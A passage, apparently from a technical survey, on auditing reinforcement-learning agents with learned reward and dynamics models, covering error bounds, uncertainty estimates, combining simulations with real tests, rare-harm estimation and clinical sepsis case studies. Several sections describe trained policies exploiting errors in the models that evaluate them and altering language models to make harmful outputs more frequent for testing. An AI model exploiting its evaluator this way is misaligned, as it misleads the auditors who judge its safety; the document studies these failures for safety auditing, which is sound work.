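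Now suppose the reward is exact, but the dynamics model puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next states. Since $\hat V$ can range from 0 to 100, misplacing 1% of the probability can change the expected value of the next state by 1. Multiplying by γ and dividing by 0.01 gives a bound of 99, which is almost as large as the full range of values.

This is the classic simulation lemma, and Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that it overcounts. Its proof lets the model misplace another full 1% at every step, which eventually adds up to more than all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr instead tracked how much probability the real and simulated futures still share. At least 99% of the shared part survives each step, so at least $0.99^t$ remains after $t$ steps. If $\varepsilon_R$ is the largest reward error and δ the largest share of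 misplaced probability, the error in value is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

| Error in the learned models | Classic bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1% in the reward | 1 | 1 |
| 1% in the dynamics | 99 | 49.7 |
| 1% in both | 100 | 50.3 |

With both errors present, the reward error adds only about half a point to the new bound. Once a simulated run has gone wrong and collects no reward, a reward error can't lower its value any further.

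Lobel and Parr constructed a case that reaches this bound, so no smaller bound is possible without further assumptions. In their case, the agent actually stays forever in a state with reward 1, but the model gives it a 1% chance at each step of falling permanently into a state with reward 0. The true value is 100 and the modelled value is about 50. A medical equivalent would be a model that wrongly predicts a 1% chance of a patient dying every hour.

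The same reasoning applies to the probability of harm. If the dynamics model misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, its estimate of the probability of harm over 20 steps could be off by up to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18 percentage points. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1 points would require a model that misplaces no more than about 1 part in 20,000 per step. Unlike the Lipschitz bound, this bound ignores the distance between the real and predicted states, so it treats small and large prediction errors alike.

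### Errors from limited data

These bounds assume that every error pushes the value in the same direction. When the errors come from limited data, the auditor can estimate their typical size instead. *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2004) does this for problems with few enough states to estimate each transition probability by counting and each reward by averaging.

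Value is linear in the rewards. If the auditor knew the transition probabilities exactly, random errors in the rewards would therefore add variance but no bias. Value is not linear in the transition probabilities, so errors in those add both. The follow-up paper, *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, gives the bias to second order as

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V]-V\approx\gamma^2XQV+\gamma XB$$

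$V$ is now the list of true values for all states, and $X$ is a matrix of expected discounted visits from each state to every other. $Q$ comes from the variances and covariances of the transition errors, and $B$ from the covariance between transition and reward errors. Through $B$, reward errors can also cause bias if they are correlated with transition errors.

For a policy that picks one action in each state, the paper's variance formula simplifies to

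$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat V(s_0)\big)\approx\sum_s\frac{x_s^2}{N_s}\,\mathrm{Var}\big(r+\gamma V(s')\big)$$

where $x_s$ is the expected discounted number of visits to state $s$, and $N_s$ is the number of times the logs show the policy's action in that state. The variance on the right expands to

$$\mathrm{Var}(r)+\gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}(V(s'))+2\gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}(r,V(s'))$$

The covariance is positive when high rewards tend to lead to valuable next states. For a mail-order firm, a purchase brings in money and also marks the customer as someone likely to buy again. If the sample happens to contain too many purchases, the estimates of both the rewards and the chance of reaching valuable states are too high.

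Mannor and colleagues tested the approach on the records of such a firm, with about 1.72 million customers and more than 160 million transactions. They sorted customers into 64 states by how recently and how often they had bought and how much they had spent. The estimated value had a standard error of 5.1% when they split the data into segments of 1.48 million transactions, and 2.9% with segments of 16.26 million. If the error had been inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, it would have fallen to about 1.5%.

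The 2007 paper used segments of about 657,000 observations, with roughly 10,000 per state. The estimated transition probabilities were off by only 0.0006 on average, yet the estimated value per customer had a standard deviation of $0.97 around $28.54. The bias was too small to distinguish from zero. At a discount factor of 0.98, the value from the full data fell within two estimated standard deviations 95.5% of the time, almost exactly the expected rate. At 0.996, this dropped to 92.2%, because the second-order approximation gets worse as the discount factor approaches 1.

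An auditor would usually face larger errors than these. The evaluated policy was the one the firm already used, so the logs covered it fully. A new policy may spend much of its time in states where $N_s$ is small. The 2007 paper also sampled observations separately instead of keeping each customer's history together. This ensured that the data met the model's assumption that the current state contains everything relevant about the past. Real patient histories may not meet that assumption.

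### The uncertainty Bellman equation

Instead of a sum over states, Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, use a recursion. Let $U(s)$ be the variance of the policy's value from state $s$ across all the models that remain plausible. With an unknown reward, their uncertainty Bellman equation is

$$U(s)=\mathrm{Var}\big(\bar r(s)\big)+\gamma^2u(s)+\gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[U(s')\big]$$

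The first term is the uncertainty about the average reward in the current state. The second, $u(s)$, comes from uncertainty about the next transition. It is the variance in the next state's value under the average model, minus the part due to chance. The last term carries over the uncertainty from later states. An earlier version of the equation gave only an upper limit on the variance, because it did not correct fully for chance. In a small example, that limit was 21.3, while the true variance was 15.7.

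The equation has no covariance term because Luis and colleagues assume that the reward and the transition probabilities are independent in every state. They also assume that errors in different states are independent and that no run visits the same state twice. Making the time step part of the state satisfies the last assumption. But if a patient responds to insulin the same way at noon and at one o'clock, the errors for those two hours are also the same, and treating them as independent understates the total.

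Correlation between reward errors in different states can greatly increase the error in value. Suppose the dynamics are known, γ = 0.99, and the learned reward has a standard error of 0.01 in each state. If the errors are independent, the equation gives a standard error in value of $0.01/\sqrt{1-0.99^2}$, or about 0.07. If every state has the same error, the standard error in value is 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, about 14 times as large.

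It is natural to assume that errors are independent across states when the auditor estimates each state separately from its own records. A neural network, however, uses the same weights for every state, so an error in one state tends to come with similar errors in others. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* discusses the difficulty of using the equation with neural networks and proposes an approximation.

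### A risk estimate over 20 steps

Suppose an agent runs for 20 steps. At each step, the dynamics model gives it a 0.2% chance of entering a dangerous state, with a plausible range of 0.1% to 0.4%. According to the learned reward, 50% of these visits cause harm, with a plausible range of 25% to 75%. If $q$ is the chance of entering the state and $h$ the chance that a visit is harmful, the risk of harm over the whole run is

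$$1-(1-qh)^{20}$$

The central estimate of the risk is 2.0%. It falls to 0.5% if $h$ and $q$ are both at the low end of their ranges and rises to 5.8% if both are at the high end. Knowing only one of them exactly would still leave a wide range. The risk could be anywhere from 1.0% to 3.9% if the auditor knew that $h$ was 50%, and from 1.0% to 3.0% if the auditor knew that $q$ was 0.2%.

The probability of the extremes depends on whether the two errors are correlated. Suppose each number has a 25% chance of being at its low end, a 50% chance of being at its central value and a 25% chance of being at its high end.

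| Relation between the errors | Average risk | Range | Chance that the risk is 5.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.2% | 0.5% to 5.8% | 1 in 16 |
| Both low or both high | 2.6% | 0.5% to 5.8% | 1 in 4 |
| One low when the other is high | 1.9% | 1.5% to 2.0% | 0 |

An auditor who has to show that the risk is below 5% would report a 6% chance of failure if the errors are independent, and a 25% chance if they occur together. Separate reports on the two models would look the same in both cases.

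### Why the errors go together

Both models often learn from the same records. If each logged step has a 0.2% chance of reaching a dangerous state, there is a 14% chance that 1,000 steps never include it. The dynamics model then has no example of entering that state, and the learned reward has no label for what happens there, so both are likely to underestimate the risk. Hidden confounders can also make both models underestimate risk. In the earlier example of hidden frailty, the records could understate both how often a high dose leads to a crisis and how much damage the crisis does.

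The reward model also has to score states that the dynamics model generates. Suppose a dose brings half of all patients to a dangerously low glucose of 50 mg/dL and the other half to 150. A dynamics model trained to predict the average would predict 100 for everyone. Even a reward model that is right about every real patient would miss the harm, because nobody in the simulation has low blood sugar. Testing the reward model on real charts would not reveal the problem.

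Errors in the other direction are also possible if a rollout reaches an impossible state and the reward model gives it an extreme score. The bounds above assume rewards between 0 and 1, but many learned rewards have no such limits. If the true maximum for a whole run is 100 and an impossible state has a calculated value of 1,000, a dynamics model that gives that state a 1% probability adds 10 to the expected value of the next state. Clipping the learned reward to a fixed range is an easy precaution, although a clipped score can still be wrong.

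### When the policy was trained on the models that audit it

Developers often train an agent in the same learned models they later use to evaluate it. Training can then favour policies that benefit from errors in the dynamics model as well as in the reward model.

Selection inflates estimates even without training. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. For example, suppose three options are all worth zero, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average 0.85. With 200 options, it will average about 2.7.

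GLUCOSE was the best of 200 candidates, and the confidence interval around its estimated value implies a standard error of about 0.03. If that interval included all the error, and the other candidates' estimates were about as precise, choosing the best candidate would have inflated its estimate by at most about 0.09 on average. The model's estimated advantage over clinicians fell by 0.90 in the multi-hospital data, so under these assumptions selection could explain only a small part of the drop. Errors in the fitted value function that the interval does not include could explain more.

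Training a policy amounts to choosing from a far larger set. *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates* measured the resulting overestimate in the mail-order data. When Mannor and colleagues used the same 1.6 million observations to find the best mailing policy and to evaluate it, they overestimated its value by an average of 6.3% of the true optimum of $33.59. That is about $2.10 per customer, or over 40% of the best policy's true gain over the firm's existing one.

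Evaluating the policy on separate data removed this bias, but only because the errors in the two samples were independent. According to the paper, errors from a wrong assumption about the form of the model will appear in both samples, so separate data won't remove them.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that such problems are hard to rule out in principle. It calls a learned dynamics model exploitable if one policy has a higher value than another in the model but a lower true value. The paper proves that, for a known reward, any sufficiently rich set of policies contains such a pair, unless the model ranks every policy correctly or all policies have the same value. Restricting the set to nearly optimal policies does not remove the problem. The proof considers small changes to a policy. Unless the changes that raise its value in the model are the same ones that raise its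 true value, some change raises one value and lowers the other, and the policies before and after that change form an exploitable pair.

The theorem covers only problems with a finite number of states and actions, and it doesn't show that the reversals are large or that training will find them. The paper also calculates how accurate the model must be to prevent large reversals. With γ = 0.99 and 1% of the probability misplaced, the calculation rules out only reversals in which one policy beats another by more than about 50 points out of 100 in the model and loses by more than that in reality. Lowering this threshold to 1 point requires a model that misplaces no more than about 1 part in 10,000 of the probability. With a 1% error, the 1-point guarantee holds only if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most 11 steps.

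Ariq and Ahmad took ten trained policies for each of two simulated robot tasks, a running cheetah and a walker, and trained them further inside a fixed learned model. The policies' real returns fell by an average of 22.4 points on the cheetah task and 28.5 on the walker task, while their predicted returns fell by only 4.6 and 17.5. In one case, the real return dropped from 328.8 to 150.0 while the prediction rose slightly, from 371.6 to 372.9.

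This differs from the usual pattern of exploitation, in which the predicted score rises while real performance falls. An auditor looking only for suspiciously high predictions would have missed the cheetah policy that lost more than half its real return. The experiment covered only two tasks and 20 policies. It also used a learned dynamics model with short additional training, so longer training might produce the usual pattern as well.

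The auditor can reduce the problem by fitting new models to data the developer never used, preferably with a different kind of model and labels from different people. This removes the advantage a policy gains from random errors in the developer's models, but errors caused by information missing from all the data remain.

### Posterior sampling and worst-case sets

Bayesian reward learning evaluates a policy under many sampled rewards. An auditor can extend this to the dynamics model as well by sampling full sets of transition probabilities and rewards, then calculating the policy's value under each set.

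Valdettaro and Faisal (2024), in *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation*, separated uncertainty about the transition probabilities from chance variation in the return. They did this for problems with up to about 1,000 states, including a model of sepsis treatment. They took the reward as known and sampled only the transition probabilities. For each sample, they solved equations for the mean and variance of the return, which was more efficient than simulating runs when the horizon was long.

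The result depends on the prior, the probabilities assumed before seeing any data. Valdettaro and Faisal warn that a generic prior can give too much weight to outcomes never observed. Suppose an action has 1,000 possible next states and the prior counts as one imaginary observation of each. After 20 real observations of that action, the model would still assign more than 95% of the probability to states that never followed it in the data. They used a sparser prior to avoid this.

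If the reward is also uncertain, the auditor should sample it jointly with the dynamics, because sampling them separately assumes that their errors are independent. A simple way to do this is to bootstrap whole patient histories, including their labels, and refit both models to each resample. This still can't account for a harm that is missing from the records.

The auditor can then report a low percentile of the sampled values. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, studied how to find the policy with the best such percentile:

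$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\;y\quad\text{subject to}\quad P\big(V(\pi)\ge y\big)\ge1-\alpha$$

The probability is over the plausible models, and α might be 5%. Research on uncertainty in both rewards and transitions has found that some versions of the problem can be solved efficiently while others are intractable. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Meraklı and Küçükyavuz, 2019) applies a similar measure to disaster relief when costs and transitions are both uncertain.

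The difficulty is mostly in searching for the best policy. An auditor already has a policy and only needs to evaluate it, so they can take 1,000 draws and use roughly the 50th lowest value as the 5th percentile. The percentile does not show how bad the values below it are, so it can look safe even if 4% of the plausible models predict a disaster.

*Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) notes that optimising the percentile is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for solving it in general. A common substitute is to define a set of plausible models and use the policy's lowest value over the set. If the true model is in the set, the true value can't be lower than this. The auditor doesn't have to say how likely each model is or how the errors are related.

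The disadvantage is that the worst case may combine errors that would almost never occur together. In the earlier example, each state's reward has a standard error of 0.01. If the set allows each reward to be off by two standard errors, the worst case lowers every reward by 0.02 and the total value by 2. If the errors are independent, two standard errors in the total value come to only 0.14. If one error affects every state, two standard errors come to 2, and the worst-case set gives the right answer. Valdettaro and Faisal say that policies designed for the worst case are often too conservative, and prefer to optimise the average over plausible models. Averaging is reasonable for choosing a treatment policy, but an audit for rare harm also has to show how bad outcomes would be under less likely models.

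An auditor can use both methods by sampling the quantities that can be estimated from the data and setting a range for the rest. In the 20-step example, the logs might contain enough visits to estimate the chance of entering the dangerous state, but no labels showing how often those visits cause harm. Averaging over the three possible values of $q$ gives a risk of 1.1% if 25% of visits are harmful and 3.3% if 75% are. If the limit is 2%, the decision depends on labels that the auditor doesn't have.

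## How much real testing is still needed?

An auditor who can run the agent for real a limited number of times can measure a simulator's errors instead of only bounding them. The auditor can then use many simulated runs to make the estimate of the agent's performance precise, and the few real runs to correct its bias.

### Correcting a simulator with real runs

Suppose the auditor runs the agent in $n$ real situations, simulates the same $n$ situations, and simulates $N$ others as well. If $Y_i$ is a real outcome and $f_i$ the simulated one, the prediction-powered estimate of the average real outcome is

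$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)$$

For example, if the agent succeeds in 90% of the extra simulations, and its real success rate in the paired tests is 6 points below its simulated one, the estimate is 84%. The estimate is unbiased even if the simulator is inaccurate, as long as the real tests are a random sample of the situations that matter. Its variance is $\mathrm{Var}(f)/N+\mathrm{Var}(Y-f)/n$, and running more simulations reduces only the first term.

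The PPI++ method described earlier for graders multiplies the simulated part by a factor λ. With the best λ, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, showed that the variance is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{n}\Big(1-\frac{N}{N+n}\rho^2\Big)$$

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes. With unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.5 saves 25% of the real tests, and a correlation of 0.9 saves 81%. For self-driving cars at intersections, 138 paired tests and 781 extra simulations measured the average distance to the nearest vehicle as precisely as 807 real tests would have. For a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07 and the simulator helped very little.

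*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) reports saving just over 25% of real trials on a robot arm, with a correlation of 0.72 and 60 paired trials, though the formula suggests a saving of nearly half. The method keeps λ at 1 and uses intervals that are valid at any sample size, which reduces precision somewhat. When the correlation was about zero, the method saved no trials.

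Choosing λ from the data also has drawbacks. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proved that for normally distributed data, PPI++ does worse than real tests alone unless the correlation is above $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is 0.24 for 20 tests. The paper also found that intervals tend to be too narrow when the same tests determine both λ and the estimate.

Simulation saves few real tests when harms are rare. Suppose a harm occurs once in 1,000 runs, and a simulator, like the grader in the earlier example, catches 90% of these cases and gives a false alarm in 0.5% of the other runs. The correlation between its predictions and real harm is then 0.37, so even unlimited simulation saves only 14% of the real tests.

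### When the only real runs are logs

Before deployment, the auditor may have no real runs of the target policy. *PERRY* presents two methods that correct a simulator with logs from the behaviour policy instead, using importance weights to account for the difference between the policies.

DR-PPI estimates the target policy's average value. The auditor splits the $n$ logged runs in half and fits a generative model to the first half. The auditor then simulates $N$ runs of the target policy, with returns $\tilde G_i$, and corrects their average with the second half of the logs:

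$$\hat V_1=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde G_i+\frac{2}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n/2}\big(w_jG_j-\bar G_j\big)$$

Here $w_jG_j$ is the weighted return of a logged run, and $\bar G_j$ is the average return of several simulated runs of the target policy from the same starting state. The auditor swaps the halves, repeats the calculation and averages the two results. The confidence interval is based on the normal distribution.

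CP-Gen estimates the value from one particular starting state:

1. Fit a generative model to half of the logs.
2. From the starting state of each logged run, simulate runs of the behaviour policy and record how far the real return is from each simulated one.
3. Weight these differences to reflect the target policy. Each weight is an average of importance ratios over pairs of runs with similar starting states and similar differences.
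4. Find the range that contains the middle 95% of the weighted differences.
5. Simulate the target policy from the chosen state, and add this range to its average return.

Both methods assume bounded rewards and weights, and they need the same coverage and known behaviour probabilities as importance sampling. DR-PPI's guarantee holds only as the numbers of logged and simulated runs grow. CP-Gen also needs similar states to lead to similar actions and outcomes, and it loses some coverage because it pools runs that are only roughly alike.

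The theorem for CP-Gen covers the difference between one real and one simulated return, not the average difference. Suppose 1% of real runs end in a disaster that lowers the return by 1,000 points and never happens in the simulator, while all other differences are within 5 points and average zero. The 95% range would leave out the disasters, even though they lower the average real return by 10 points.

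*PERRY* tests the methods on a simulated shop that orders stock, a sepsis simulator, a simulated running robot (HalfCheetah) and hospital records of patients given potassium. The hospital test used records of patients on lower doses as the logs and took the true value from the outcomes of patients on higher doses. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true value and their average width, over 50 repetitions (25 for the robot).

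| Setting | True average value | CP-Gen coverage | CP-Gen width | DR-PPI coverage | DR-PPI width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock ordering | −429 | 98% | 5,577 | 96% | 1,951 |
| Sepsis | −0.56 | 92% | 1.44 | 96% | 1.17 |
| Running robot | 1,976 | 92% | 64.8 | 96% | 292 |
| Potassium | 0.75 | 94% | 0.21 | 98% | 1.16 |

Coverage was close to the requested 95%, but many intervals were too wide to support a decision. One DR-PPI interval for sepsis ran from −1.45 to −0.26. Simulation also added little to what the logs already provided. DR-PPI's interval was about 20% narrower than the best one from ordinary importance sampling for sepsis, less than 1% narrower for stock ordering, and slightly wider in the other two settings. Most of the variance comes from the weighted returns, and subtracting a simulated average removes only the part of that variance that the starting state predicts.

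The correction was still essential. When the researchers added simulated runs to the logs without it, the intervals were usually much narrower but missed the true value in all four settings. For potassium, the interval was 0.711 to 0.719, while the true value was 0.746.

Errors in the behaviour policy's probabilities also reduce coverage. In the stock-ordering task, the behaviour policy chose each of 11 actions about 9.1% of the time. When the researchers added errors of one percentage point to most of these probabilities, coverage fell to 84% for CP-Gen and 90% for DR-PPI. With errors of three points, coverage was 80% for CP-Gen and 72% for DR-PPI.

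### Right ranking, wrong values

As in the earlier example of three policies, an error that is the same for every policy changes all the values but not the ranking. Ariq and Ahmad made this precise by subtracting the simulation identity for one policy, μ, from the identity for another, π:

$$\big(V(\pi)-V(\mu)\big)-\big(\hat V(\pi)-\hat V(\mu)\big)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[b^\pi]-\mathbb{E}_{d^\mu}[b^\mu]}{1-\gamma}$$

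Here $b$ is the combined reward and dynamics error at each step. The error in the comparison depends on the difference between the two policies' average errors, so any error they share cancels out.

Ariq and Ahmad tested this on two simulated locomotion tasks, a running cheetah and a walker. For each task, they trained agents with three algorithms and three random seeds and saved five versions of each, giving 45 policies. They simulated each policy 128 times in a learned dynamics model and ran it 50 times in the actual environment, with 500 steps per run.

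The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between simulated and real returns was 0.962 for the cheetah and 0.800 for the walker. If there were no ties, the model reversed about 2% of the 990 pairs for the cheetah and 10% for the walker. The model predicted the walker's returns much less accurately than their ranking. The highest real return was 171, but the highest predicted return was 136.5.

Even if a model ranks policies well overall, its top-ranked policy may not be a good choice. As the number of walker policies to choose from grew from 8 to 32, the average loss from picking the one the model ranked highest rose from 0.047 to 0.083 on a normalised scale, consistent with the optimizer's curse. On the cheetah task, the loss was tiny and fell as the number of policies grew.

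Ariq and Ahmad's procedure, RAVEL, ranks the policies by simulated return and then checks the ranking with real tests. It runs a leading policy and a challenger for real from the same starting conditions, and corrects the simulated gap between them by the average difference in their simulation errors. It eliminates a policy only when a confidence interval shows that another is better. The intervals are valid for all pairs at once and at every stage of testing.

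Matching the starting conditions for both policies had little effect on variance, changing the standard deviation by −2.5% for the cheetah and +1.9% for the walker. Matching should reduce variance if the simulator makes similar errors for both policies, but the correlation between those errors was only 0.007 for the cheetah and 0.090 for the walker. Different policies soon reach different states, so starting from the same one makes little difference after 500 steps.

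The intervals covered the true gaps more than 99.7% of the time on both tasks, but they were too wide to be useful. After eight tests, they settled 13.2% of decisions on the cheetah task and none on the walker task. The intervals are wide because RAVEL's formula, with eight candidates and 95% confidence, still gives a margin of about 1.6 times the largest possible difference in simulation error after eight tests.

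RAVEL can also return its best guess when the intervals are inconclusive. With two or four real tests on the walker task, these guesses were better than those of a method using only real tests (a loss of 0.019 against 0.028 with four), but with eight they were worse (0.018 against 0.012). RAVEL did not reach the researchers' target of halving the number of real runs on either task.

Real tests were also poor at detecting damage from further training in the fixed model, which had lowered real returns much more than predicted ones. The model got the order wrong in 30% of cases on the cheetah task and 20% on the walker task. Two or four real tests detected none of these errors. Eight detected two-thirds of them on the cheetah task but none on the walker task.

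Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, give a reason to spend real tests on the selected policy rather than on a random sample of candidates. If a model seriously overrates one candidate in 1,000, a random sample will rarely include one. But if the overrated candidates get the highest scores, choosing the top scorer from 200 candidates will select an overrated one up to 18% of the time. Ma and Zhao also proved that a model cannot reduce the number of real tests needed to certify the best of a fixed list, unless results for one candidate carry information about others. Their experiments were on neural network design, not agents.

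### The rule of three

Suppose an agent completes $n$ independent real runs without causing harm. If its true harm rate is $p$, the probability of this happening is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability is 5%, which gives

$$p\approx\frac3n$$

This gives about 3,000 clean runs for a bound of 1 in 1,000, as stated earlier, and about 300,000 for a bound of 1 in 100,000. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require this calculation for side effects that did not appear in trials.

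A safe agent can easily fail this test. If its true harm rate is 1 in 200,000, half the limit, it has a 78% chance of causing at least one harm in 300,000 runs. After one harm, the auditor would need about 474,000 runs in total, with no further harms, to support the same bound. Measuring the rate takes even more runs. *SCARCE* (2026) gives a figure of roughly 10 million runs for estimating a probability of about 1 in 100,000 to within 10%.

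A software agent might complete 300,000 runs in a test environment, but for GLUCOSE each run is a patient, and its training data included only 5,228 patients. The runs must also be independent and resemble actual use. If a fault affects every patient at hospitals with a certain monitor, 300,000 patients at 30 hospitals amount to only 30 tests for that fault. Missed harms also weaken the bound, so if reviewers detect 90% of harms, the auditor needs about 333,000 apparently clean runs instead of 300,000.

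### Making rare harms more common in tests

Stratified sampling divides situations into groups, tests the riskier groups more heavily, and weights each group's harm rate by that group's share of actual use. The simulator from the rare-harm example could supply the groups. It predicts harm in 0.59% of situations, and about 15% of those lead to real harm. If the auditor runs about 18% of the real tests on these situations, the estimate is as precise as one from seven times as many random tests. Using the same simulator with random tests reduces the number needed by only 14%.

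The auditor has to know how common each group will be after deployment. If high-risk situations are twice as common as assumed, their contribution to the harm rate doubles. Stratification also does little to reduce the number of clean runs needed for a strict bound, because most situations are in the group that the simulator predicts to be safe. Showing that harm in this group is rarer than 1 in 100,000 still takes about 300,000 clean runs.

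Importance sampling can also change the agent or its environment to make failures more common, then weight the results to correct for the change. Suppose an agent fails once in 100,000 runs, and an altered version makes every failure 10,000 times as likely. The altered version fails about 100 times in 1,000 runs. Giving each failure a weight of 1/10,000 estimates the original failure rate with a typical error of about 10%. Reaching the same accuracy with the unaltered agent and environment would take about 10 million runs.

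This method suits language models because the auditor can calculate the probability of an output under both the original and altered models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered models' internal activations to make harmful answers more likely. They estimated probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than ordinary testing needed.

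In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) changed the model's weights instead, and tested events as rare as 1 in a billion. In one group of tests, on events rarer than 1 in 10 million, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even after accounting for the training of the altered model. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples on a small model, 95% of them were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability on average. Yang and colleagues used events whose probability they could check independently, such as certain tokens appearing in the output. It may be much harder to alter a model so that it more often causes harm through a long series of tool calls.

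The altered agent must be able to produce every kind of failure that the original agent can, and must produce the important ones often enough. Suppose the original agent deletes data through one sequence of actions with probability 1 in 100,000, and through another with probability 9 in 100,000. If the altered agent almost never produces the second sequence, the auditor will probably report about 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the true risk. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) warns that such underestimates can go unnoticed because the results may look stable.

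The estimate also depends on the judge that labels outputs as harmful, and it applies only to the prompts tested. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a question, even without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. If the agent acts in a learned simulator, importance sampling estimates how often it fails there but doesn't correct for the simulator's errors.

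### Staged release

When testing cannot bound the agent's harm tightly enough, a developer can release the agent in stages. The agent first runs silently, as Desman and colleagues proposed for GLUCOSE, then acts in a small number of cases, often under supervision. The developer expands its use only if the upper bound on harm is low enough for the next stage.

By the rule of three, the harm rate after 300 clean runs could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, expanding to a total of 3,000 runs would cause about 27 harms on average. Doubling the total to 600 would cause about three, but it takes ten doublings to get from 300 to about 300,000. Stopping at the first harm reduces the number of harms if they appear quickly. If an injury takes a month to appear, the agent may have acted in thousands more cases by then.

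Harm can also happen for reasons unrelated to the agent. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a post-authorisation study of a painkiller, planned for 1,250 patients. If none had liver problems, the upper bound on their rate would have been 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases regardless of the drug, so they included comparison groups. A hospital releasing an insulin agent would need a comparison group for the same reason.

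If the release rule allows some harms, checking the results after every stage gives an unsafe agent several chances to pass by luck. The developer then needs intervals that remain valid under repeated checking, as RAVEL's do. Early stages may also involve easier cases or closer supervision than later ones. Retraining the agent changes the policy under audit, so clean runs of the old version no longer count directly towards the bound.

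The evidence from a staged release comes from real decisions that can harm people, so it is not strictly an estimate made before the agent acts. That evidence can justify expanding the agent's use, but the decision to begin the first live stage still has to be based on logs, simulations and tests in which the agent could do no harm.

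## What has happened in healthcare?

Researchers have used hospital records to estimate the value of treatment policies for about a decade, but they have rarely tested those policies on patients. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies that trained agents on health records. Forty-five evaluated the agent only on historical data, two ran it in a simulator and three tested it in people. Most evidence about the accuracy of these estimates therefore comes from reanalysing records or from simulators.

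### The AI Clinician

The best-known of these agents is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Komorowski and colleagues used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays. They divided each stay into four-hour steps, grouped patients with similar measurements into a limited number of states, and sorted the doses of each treatment into five levels, which gives 25 possible actions. The reward depended only on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. They estimated, using weighted importance sampling, that the agent's policy would improve survival compared with the clinicians' decisions.

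Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, examined how far such estimates can be trusted. Komorowski, Celi and Faisal worked on both this paper and the AI Clinician. The group trained its own agents on 19,275 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III and found that they tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Most of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The data included no similar patients who went untreated, so the agents learned to recommend an option clinicians rarely tried over treatments with known bad outcomes.

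Another agent could only decide when to put a patient on a ventilator, and it chose ventilation noticeably more often than clinicians did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care but had no other way to provide it. When Gottesman and colleagues let an agent choose fluids and vasopressors as well, the overuse disappeared.

The recommendations also depended on arbitrary details. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients into 100 clusters and trained an agent, then repeated this four times with different random starting points for the clustering. The new agents chose the same treatment as the first only 26% of the time. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%. Two agents choosing at random from 25 treatments would agree 4% of the time. A favourable estimate for one of these agents therefore provides little reassurance about another, even if both learned from the same patients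 with the same algorithm.

The value estimates had problems of their own. In these experiments, an agent received +100 at the end of a stay if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died, with a discount factor of 0.95 per step. The average stay lasted 13 steps and 21% of patients died, so the clinicians' policy was worth roughly

$$0.95^{13}\times(0.79\times100-0.21\times100)\approx30$$

A model learned from the records estimated the agent's value at about 70. Even if every patient survived a stay of average length, the value would be only 51. A value of 70 would require every patient to survive and the average stay to be about half as long.

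Ordinary importance sampling was no better, because its estimates varied by many orders of magnitude more than the possible range of −100 to 100. The agent appeared to outperform the clinicians under a weighted doubly robust estimator, but that estimator relied partly on the optimistic model. The apparent advantage vanished under a weighted estimator that used no model. Gottesman and colleagues also evaluated a policy that chose treatments at random and one that never treated anyone. The median estimates for all the policies were fairly close, and the estimates for each policy ranged widely. A hospital should not use an estimator to approve a new dosing policy if the estimator cannot clearly distinguish treating sepsis from leaving it untreated.

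*Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning* (Böck, Malle and colleagues, 2022) made another strong claim based on the same database, describing its agent's decisions as superhuman on the basis of historical data.

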